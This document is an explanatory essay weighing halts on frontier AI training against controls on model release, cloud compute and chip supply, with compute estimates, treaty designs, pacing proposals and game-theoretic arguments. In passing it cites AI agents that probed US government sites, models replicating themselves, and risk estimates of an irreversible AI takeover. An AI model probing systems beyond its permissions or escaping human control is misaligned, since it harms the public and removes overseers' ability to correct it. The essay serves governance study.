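# Can controls on AI deployment, cloud access and chips substitute for halting training?

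## How AI models are made and used, and where they can be controlled

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. A few companies build these models by running enormous computations on specialised chips, in data centres that can need as much electricity as a city. They then run the finished models to write software, answer questions or do research. Some people who think these systems are dangerous want governments to pause their development. Others would let development continue but control the chips it requires and the models it produces.

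The dispute is only a few years old. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued at length that governments can steer AI through its hardware. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, revived the idea of slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "pacing", or slowing the growth of capability without stopping training.

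Can governments achieve the same results as a halt (a binding stop to training beyond a stated level) by controlling the release of models, access to computing power and the supply of chips? Or do these controls come too late, miss some of what they are meant to stop, or work only when strict enough to amount to a halt?

### Weights, training, inference and compute

An AI model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that produces or improves the weights. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, even without its maker's consent.

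Compute is the processing power that both activities use. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one a single multiplication or addition, and rate chips by how many they can do per second. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, gives a simple formula for training compute:

chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds = FLOP

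Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the unit in which analysts usually count AI hardware. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Chips never run at their peak for long, and the Commission's worked examples assume that they average half of it. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds, so a training run of that length comes to

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

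This run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day. Above that level, the AI Act presumes that a model could pose "systemic risk". Real runs are of this order of magnitude or larger, although companies publish few figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also found that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, the leading runs will exceed 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026.

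Training compute can also be checked without counting chips. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. About two of the six operations per weight and token belong to the forward pass, which inference also needs. A 1,000-token answer from the same model therefore takes about 2 × 3.8 billion × 1,000, or 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP, which is one ten-billionth of the training compute.

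A training run takes far more compute than a single use of the resulting model, but those uses add up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

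### From chip-making machines to the data centre

The hardware behind a frontier model starts with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. A government can impose export controls, which legally require a licence before the machines go to certain foreign places or persons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, includes no point of control further upstream.

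Slightly more companies design chips. Nvidia leads, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Nearly all of them depend on one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. Huawei is the exception. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain, and it accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

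An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC does 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins this memory to the processor, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how authorities could control these plants under an international agreement. They could track every chip from fabrication to its installation in a known facility and refuse transfers anywhere else. They could also stop production at any plant whose output they could not track.

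The chips then go into data centres. The largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025, and a single one draws around 1,000 watts. Ownership is only slightly less concentrated than manufacture. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, in Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and cost $32 billion. In November 2026 the largest site in the world was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

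Governments already have some control over these buildings, which need permits and a connection to the grid. Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for its connection, so electricity limits construction even where nobody intends it as a control on AI. A government could go further and require owners to register their chips and admit inspectors. In the extreme case, it could order a shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

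Many developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The provider is sometimes a competitor. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). That figure covers all cloud computing, so it is only a rough guide to AI. CeSIA's *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains that regulators are interested in these firms because they run the machines, see how much each customer uses and can cut a customer off. A government could require them to use these powers on its behalf, beginning with a know-your-customer rule, which would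 require them to establish who their customers are and report some of them.

Akimitsu compares concentration in several of these markets by calculating how many firms of equal size would produce the same concentration. The result is one firm for EUV machines, about 1.2 for advanced packaging, 2.4 for memory, 7 for cloud services and nearly 9 for the use of frontier models. The last two figures are rough because they rely on proxies: cloud revenue, and traffic through one routing service called OpenRouter. Still, it is clear enough that governments have to deal with more parties in markets closer to the user.

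### From the training run to the user

Once a developer has a cluster of chips, it begins with pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and each error produces a small correction to the weights. The number of companies that can do this at the frontier depends on how "frontier" is defined. Epoch AI tracks five developers, whose estimated compute at the end of 2025 ranged from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. Akimitsu defines "frontier" much more loosely and counts 164 such models released in 2025, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American.

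Together, the five giants had an estimated 6 million H100-equivalents, out of about 16 million that Epoch AI guesses were in operation worldwide. Companies that are not training frontier models today therefore hold a good deal of compute.

At this stage, a government can require developers to report a large training run, require them to get permission for it, or forbid it. A halt means forbidding it. The EU's AI Act takes the mildest of these approaches. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer does not need permission to train. A fixed compute threshold also covers more training runs as hardware grows. The 2023 letter set its ceiling at OpenAI's GPT-4, but by December 2025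 the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs of that size every month, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process therefore combines inference, when the model attempts tasks, with training, when the developer adjusts the weights. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such later steps typically need much less compute than pretraining. A year later, Erben and colleagues found that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened, partly because developers had begun to gain so much from other methods.

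The same orders can cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, provided the legal definition of training compute includes it. The Commission's guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of private synthetic data. They exclude failed experiments and, in distillation (training one model on the outputs of a "parent" model to give it much of the parent's ability), the training of the parent.

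Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including to build the model's successor. It can begin as soon as the model works. Only the developer is involved, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. A government could require reports on internal use, set conditions for it, or place observers in the company. Amodei proposes something close to placing observers, a team of outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and has committed Anthropic to it without waiting for a law.

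Public deployment means making the model available to customers or to the general public. A company can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send in requests, or it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". About a dozen suppliers share most of the traffic that Akimitsu examined, and the largest has 19 percent. Governments could regulate deployment much as they do medicines or aircraft, by requiring tests before release, restricting who may buy, or ordering a delay or withdrawal.

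Withdrawing a model works only while the company holds the only copies. After an open release, there may be thousands of holders in dozens of countries, and an order to the original developer doesn't affect them. Theft can have the same effect on a model its developer never meant to publish. Sastry and colleagues say the likely thieves are hackers and insiders, and that a single copy needs so little compute that finding the computers running it would be extremely difficult. An order is useful earlier, when it can require whoever stores the weights to meet a security standard. Later, authorities can only pursue individual users or the data centres that serve the larger ones.

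### Three families of control

Most orders that don't regulate training itself fall into three groups, based on where they act. Release controls determine whether, when and to whom a developer may make a trained model available. Compute access controls bind cloud companies and, through them, the customers who rent chips for training or inference. Supply controls act on the chips and data centres themselves, at points ranging from ASML's chipmaking machines to building permits for data centres.

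These controls take effect at different times relative to the training run. Supply controls act years before it, and chips already sold stay useful for a long time. For Nvidia's leading designs since the V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Release controls apply only after the run is over and the weights exist. Only access controls can affect a run in progress, and they work through the company that rents computing power to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from such companies, but Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips. For those two, a government would have to direct its order to the developer's own parent company, and an order telling that company what it may train is already a control on training.

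## What a halt to training would achieve, and what counts as a substitute

People who argue over halting AI often have different halts in mind. Each halt would stop the training of models beyond a stated level, for a fixed time or until some condition is met, but they differ in the level, the length, the condition and who would have to obey.

### Three versions of a halt

The open letter of March 2023 asked developers not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The proposal has few defenders. Later that year, forecasters, activists and others who thought AI dangerous debated a pause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the letter's request, although many participants had signed the letter as a compromise. Most people expected developers to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training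 run, so the pause might not have stopped anything.

A conditional pause would start when AI reaches an agreed level of danger. Its supporters want to save the pause for the moment just before dangerous AI appears, because research on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend) goes better with advanced models to experiment on. The pause would last about as long as the lead over the nearest hostile rival. If China were two years behind, for example, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. But nobody may know when the moment has come or how long the lead is. Agreeing on a trigger in advance helps with the first problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the example of a model that can replicate itself without human help. Another variant would last until governments had set up a regulator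 to test new frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.

The third version is an open-ended international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, sets out the most detailed design. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, and the researchers believe developers are not on track to make it safe before they build it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, but smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models.

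The estimate for Grok 4's training compute is 500 times higher than this ceiling, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. To stop anyone from training in secret, the coalition would forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size, running at half its peak speed, could complete a run of 10²² FLOP, which should have been monitored, in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴.

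The agreement would also ban some research. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as capable as Grok 4 without exceeding the compute ceiling in less than six years. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would help inspectors monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers.

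The halt would have no fixed end. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting them could take decades. The halt would have to cover every country, because if only the US stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A US–Chinese halt without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The authors concede that the political will for a global agreement does not exist.

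They also reject waiting for the last safe moment, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, authorities must control inference as well as training. They particularly want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because it could then find algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. That point may be close or already past. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A halt that began now would probably need rules on what existing models and chips may do, as well as a ceiling on training.

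### How pacing differs from a halt

Pacing would slow the growth of capability while training continues. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the option of slowing down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

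In September, Amodei went further, writing that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed first placing evaluators inside the companies, then having democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and then having those countries seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because he thought studying the alignment risks of the models of that time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

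His second essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government or licensed testers could block a release or internal training.
- Every company at or near the frontier would have to admit outside evaluators.
- A waiting period would delay the use of a significantly stronger model to improve the next one.
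- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggests that the waiting period should be 60 to 90 days at first, and that an agency could extend it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

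Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed by the 14-day wait. If six more generations of models separate the takeoff of self-improving AI from the point where humans can no longer stop it, six such waits would gain 84 days. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, which is much closer to the year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals are generous, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

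On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

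They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed it a week earlier as a shared basis for pacing and published OpenAI's results. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that the score describes a model after pretraining and leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model more capable without changing its score. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values the measure for research but thinks a complete pacing system would have to make up for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

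Pacing and a halt can overlap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but its fifth principle would stop a company from training a stronger model until it had better safeguards. That would be a conditional halt for any company that reached the threshold without those safeguards. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would also be a conditional halt if a government made them binding.

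The deeper disagreement is about how much careful development can reduce the risks. Amodei believes that developers can make them very small by building AI well, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On his view, some extra time at each step may be enough. Scher and colleagues think that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. If so, pacing mostly postpones the disaster, unless developers are kept from crossing the thresholds until the problem is solved.

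### Five functions of a halt

A halt that worked as intended would do five things:

1. No stronger model would come into existence.
2. Nobody would use a stronger model internally, including to build its successors.
3. There would be nothing stronger to steal or distil.
4. Safety researchers and institutions would gain time.
5. Rivals would have to keep to the same limit.

The second and third follow from the first, since nobody can use or steal a model that doesn't exist. This is a large part of a halt's appeal. A government that lets training continue has to achieve each separately, by supervising how a company uses its own model and by protecting the weights and outputs from everyone else.

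A halt does much less about models that already exist. People can still steal them, misuse them and use them for AI research. Barnett and colleagues therefore distinguish between the powers to restrict training, post-training (further improving a model after pretraining) and inference. Once developers have trained a dangerous model, only the last two help much.

The fourth function depends on what researchers can do with the time. Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that researchers need advanced models to study, and that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. This was a good objection to stopping at GPT-4. It is weaker today if Amodei is right that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", because researchers could spend a halt studying them. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would also want years to prepare for mass unemployment,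 misuse and concentrations of power, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Not every halt performs the fifth function. The 2023 letter was not binding, and the companies that cared most about safety were the most likely to comply. A company that stops on its own gives up its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees who signed the July letter acknowledged that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Häggström disagrees, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its competitors do. Even so, one company's restraint leaves the others free to train. Of the three versions, only the international halt is designed to hold every rival to the same limit, and its authors don't promise that it would succeed. They name countries outside the agreement and secret state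 projects in participating countries as the main threats.

Any comparison between halts and other controls should assume equally realistic versions of both. It would be unfair to compare a perfectly enforced halt with export controls that smugglers evade, or flawless export controls with a voluntary six-month pause.

### Substitutes, complements and enforcement tools

A measure is a full substitute for a halt if it performs all five functions about as well as a halt would and lets training continue. A partial substitute performs only some of them that well. What counts as similar performance depends on the function, but for most of them it can be measured in time. If a halt would keep a rival from building a stronger model for five years and an export control would do so for one, the export control is useful but not close to a substitute.

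A complement does something useful alongside a halt. For example, a rule that keeps terrorists from using an existing model to design a weapon addresses a danger that a halt to training would leave in place. An enforcement tool is used to carry out the halt itself. The same measure can belong to more than one category, depending on how a government uses it. A register of every large data centre is an enforcement tool if the government uses it to find and stop all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the government only uses it to check whether customers are under sanctions, companies can keep training stronger models.

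The definition of a full substitute is demanding because a control must stop developers from training stronger models to serve the first function, which makes it very much like a halt. The main exception is a measure that makes larger runs impossible without forbidding them, such as a worldwide stop to the production of AI chips. Supporters of release controls could fairly object that the first function matters only because of the harm a model might do, and that a model locked in a secure data centre harms nobody. The second and third functions therefore deserve close attention, because if a control prevented dangerous internal use and theft, little would be lost by allowing the model to exist.

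Most designs for a halt rely on control of chokepoints, the stages of supply where so few firms operate that controlling them controls the rest, although people often treat a halt and chokepoint control as alternatives. Barnett and colleagues reviewed five plans, two of them their own, that involve halting dangerous AI activities to some extent. One would stop chip production, and another would have states threaten sabotage to deter each other from building destabilising AI. All five require substantial control over compute, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. Participants in the 2023 debate also assumed that governments would enforce a ban by monitoring chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not join the ban.

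Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, members would locate existing chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections. They would track new chips from the factory and then check whether the owners were using them for inference or training. For countries outside the agreement, members would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If those failed, they could move on to sanctions and eventually to other ways of disrupting a project.

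Proposing "chokepoints instead of a halt" can therefore confuse the means with the end. Chip tracking can help locate the chips that a training ban would cover, but it doesn't itself limit what anyone may train. Anyone who proposes chip controls instead of a halt has to say what the controls are for. If the purpose is to stop everyone from training stronger models, the proposal is a halt enforced through hardware. If the purpose is to keep one country behind while others advance, it is a different policy and performs at most part of the fifth function.

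The two sides can still agree on much of the practical work. The employees' letter asked for tools without asking anyone to use them yet, and a government could build many of the same tools before deciding whether it wanted a halt. Some are ready, as Barnett and colleagues found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or verifying that a chip plant has shut down. They judged that location tracking built into chips and limits on use enforced by hardware were much further off.

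### Compute overhang

The best-known objection to a halt is that it could make later progress more abrupt. AI improves partly because companies get more and better chips, and partly because researchers find better algorithms. A ban on large training runs doesn't directly stop either, so when it ends, every developer can use all the chips and ideas that have accumulated in the meantime. This stored-up potential is called compute overhang.

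Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 projection that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, that would add a factor of nine over the same period. The first big run after a two-year halt could then have roughly 90 times as much effective compute as the last run before it. After a six-month halt, the factor would be about three. Without a halt, developers would have spread the same increase over several models and could have tested each one before building the next. The objection is therefore about the size of the steps, since a halt doesn't by itself make AI more powerful than it would have been by that date.

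Recent data make the problem look more serious. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Half a year of progress now equals about three and a half years at the old rate. If this continues, a large jump could follow even a short halt. The faster rate also strengthens the case for slowing down, because it leaves less time to test each model.

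One reply is to stop chips and ideas from accumulating as well. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily because the plants that make them are few, large and expensive. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips, if governments acted soon enough. The research ban in Scher and colleagues' agreement would stop the accumulation of ideas. A halt to training would probably also weaken demand for chips, though companies would still need them for inference.

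Governments could also end a halt gradually by raising the compute ceiling a little at a time. Belrose doubted that they would manage it, arguing that as countries outside the halt caught up, those inside would come under pressure to lift it quickly. Overhang is therefore mostly a problem for halts that end suddenly or leave out important rivals. A six-month pause that stopped neither chip production nor research would risk overhang. A global halt that covered both would carry much less of that risk, but it would be far harder to agree on.

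Release controls also create an overhang. If a government delays the release of models but lets companies keep training, each company's private models pull ahead of what the public has seen. The company can study each step, which is an advantage over a halt, but everyone else faces the whole jump in capability when the control ends. That jump could also come much faster than one after a halt, because a developer can release a finished model in a day, whereas training a new one after a halt takes weeks or months. A thief who has the weights could use the model even before the control ends.

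## The argument that these controls are more feasible than a halt

A government may reasonably prefer a weaker policy that it can carry out to a stronger one that it can't. The case for controlling releases, cloud access and chips often rests on this thought. In full, it has five premises:

1. A halt works only if rival countries can trust or verify one another, and they can't.
2. One government can control releases and supply on its own, under existing law.
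3. These controls bind only a few firms.
4. They prevent harmful uses of AI and preserve its benefits.
5. A halt has neither a clear legal basis nor political support.

The premises come from different people, some of whom would reject the conclusion. The premises also mix three kinds of feasibility. A policy is technically feasible if people could carry it out and check that others were doing the same. It is legally feasible if somebody has the authority to order it, and politically feasible if those with the authority would use it.

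### Trust between rivals

Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) that rival states do not trust each other enough for even a moderate halt. By this Amir means a conditional slowdown among the few developers at the frontier, with agreed thresholds and some form of verification. Each country would have to slow down today without knowing whether its rival had done so. The United States would want proof that China was complying, and China would hesitate to stop while American firms were ahead. Amir considers nuclear arms control a good model for the rules but a poor one for enforcement, because inspectors can examine uranium centrifuges, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent from around the world.

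The technical half of this argument is too pessimistic. Inspectors would have to know where the large clusters of chips were and what their owners ran on them, but they would not have to examine a model. Barnett and colleagues found that tracking and inspection are already feasible. Amir's argument is stronger for algorithms and talent, which nobody can count.

The political half depends on what each country wants. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this description may make cooperation look harder than it is. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back runs a 50 percent risk of human extinction, and otherwise it leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the risk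 is 60 percent. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world order lies somewhere between one led by the country and one led by its rival.

Carlsmith leaves the value of these outcomes open. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to a country, a world it leads is worth 1, a world its rival leads is worth *v*, and the shared outcome lies halfway between the last two. If the rival holds back, the country's choices are worth:

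- rushing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- holding back: 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45*v*

If the rival holds back, holding back is better as long as *v* is above about 0.11, so the country only has to think that a world led by its rival would be about a ninth as good as one it led itself. But if the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because getting there first is worth 0.5 and coming second is worth 0.4*v*. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both race or both hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and each player mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back.

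A government will still race if it sees defeat as almost as bad as extinction or, as Carlsmith concedes, if it doesn't believe in the risk. The present US government is close to the second position. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump believes fears about AI are overblown. In September 2026 Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

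Controls at chokepoints only partly avoid the trust problem. Amir's own test is whether a country gains from a restraint regardless of what its rivals do. An export control on chips can pass this test, since the exporting country doesn't need China's consent. A release rule is a mixed case because it may protect a country's own people from misuse, but, as with a one-country halt, that country's developers lose sales while foreign developers carry on.

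Amir doesn't recommend either. He favours crisis lines between the major powers and a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, and he doubts that chip controls work. Within a year of the US tightening those controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. One phone processor is weak evidence about AI chips, of which Huawei still makes a small share. Still, anyone who uses Amir's argument against a halt has to explain why it doesn't also count against chip controls.

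### How long the United States could stop alone

A country that cannot get an agreement could halt training by itself. The usual objection is that its rivals would win. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no enforcement method that could persuade them to stop.

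*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off the supply of both. The two estimates imply that Chinese developers would advance at between one third and two thirds of their current speed during a halt.

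The AI Futures Project's forecast of a year is twice the six months that Scher and colleagues thought possible. Most of the gap would disappear if Chinese developers relied less on American work than the AI Futures Project believes, because the time they need to catch up would then be close to the length of the American lead. Both figures are estimates, so a careful planner might assume six to twelve months.

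The AI Futures Project says US companies are far from able to keep out the intelligence services of a major power. If they race to superhuman AI with their present security, China could steal it almost as soon as they build it. Slowing down while quickly improving security might therefore give the US a longer lead when it mattered most. If China seemed about to take over, the US could speed up again.

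The group gives illustrative numbers for how much the extra time might help. Suppose that 1.5 years would normally separate AI that fully automates coding from AI that beats the top human experts at nearly everything, and that going at full speed carried a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. A well-run American system of risk limits might reduce this risk to around 40 percent with the US still ahead of China. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is still horrifying. An international agreement could gain years or decades, whereas the US alone could gain about one year, and only once, by what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Release controls have an advantage here because developers can keep training and a country doesn't have to give up its lead.

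### One government and a few firms

Controls on chips and finished models also have more legal precedent than a halt. The US has used export law against Chinese chip buyers for years. In June 2026, as Amir recounts, its Commerce Department acted alone and without a treaty to force Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which the company could do only by disabling them for everyone.

However, existing powers cover less than many supporters of release controls want, as AI companies' lobbying for new powers suggests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further by requiring testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. Until Congress acts, the company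 is backing state legislation, including Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

The argument also tends to compare a national control with an international halt, although a national halt would also need only one government. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could impose one today with almost no preparation, for instance by requiring each frontier company to use all its compute for answering outside customers' requests. The companies would keep earning money but have no compute left for training. Auditors with wide access could check how compute was used, and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. The scheme would have gaps, because a company could stockpile training data beforehand and its engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models. Some of the group's other measures might need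 an act of Congress.

A worldwide control on chips would require cooperation from several governments, including those of the Netherlands and Taiwan. Technical and legal feasibility depends more on how many countries are involved than on whether the policy halts training or controls a chokepoint.

The number of firms raises a similar problem. Villasenor's *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2023 soon after the open letter, argued that officials would have no easy way even to list the companies and universities that a moratorium covered. They would have to rely on self-reporting, and because data and computing power were readily available, violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower.

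This argument is less convincing for the frontier of 2026, where a handful of developers train their models in huge data centres. Carlsmith considers their dependence on so much compute from such a specific supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI. The small number of firms is an equally good reason to think that chokepoint controls could work and that a halt could work.

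Villasenor's questions about where to draw the line have held up better. Someone would have to choose a threshold, decide how to measure models against it, and decide whether the halt covers research that makes small models more powerful. If algorithms keep improving, more and more companies will be able to reach a given level of capability. A regulator would have to watch all of them to enforce a halt, and a similar number to enforce release rules.

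### Benefits and harmful uses

Villasenor warned that a moratorium would delay the benefits of AI in drug development, medical diagnosis, education and legal services. Londoño (2026) makes a similar case in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. After Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for a pause, Londoño replied that a pause would stop medical breakthroughs and progress in farming, public services and new businesses.

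A halt on training alone would leave much of this intact, because most of Londoño's examples come from existing models. The world would lose whatever only a stronger model could provide, which might be a great deal, though nobody can yet say what it is.

Londoño's point about cyber defence is harder to answer. Attackers don't need the best model, because a well-staffed group can make up for a slightly weaker one with more labour. Defenders need to stay ahead of them, and a pause would let attackers catch up. The argument is strongest against a halt that binds only responsible companies. Under a global halt, attackers would not get a stronger model either, though they would have longer to learn to exploit the models they had.

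It is also doubtful that chokepoint controls can remove the harms and keep the benefits. Sanders cited a Stanford team's use of AI to create new viruses as a reason to pause. Londoño cites the same work as a reason to continue, because the viruses killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. A regulator who wanted to allow medical uses but prevent weapons development would have to judge who was asking for access and why. Selling access only to approved laboratories might partly achieve this, but it would not restrict the use of a model whose weights were public.

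### Whether stopping is easier than regulating

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger (2026) reverses the usual comparison, arguing that stopping AI is an easier way to reduce the risks to an acceptable level than regulating it. By stopping he means an international treaty to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, so his halt is itself the most extreme form of supply control. To test the regulatory alternative, he imagines an agreement between the US and China that lets AI development continue in authorised directions.

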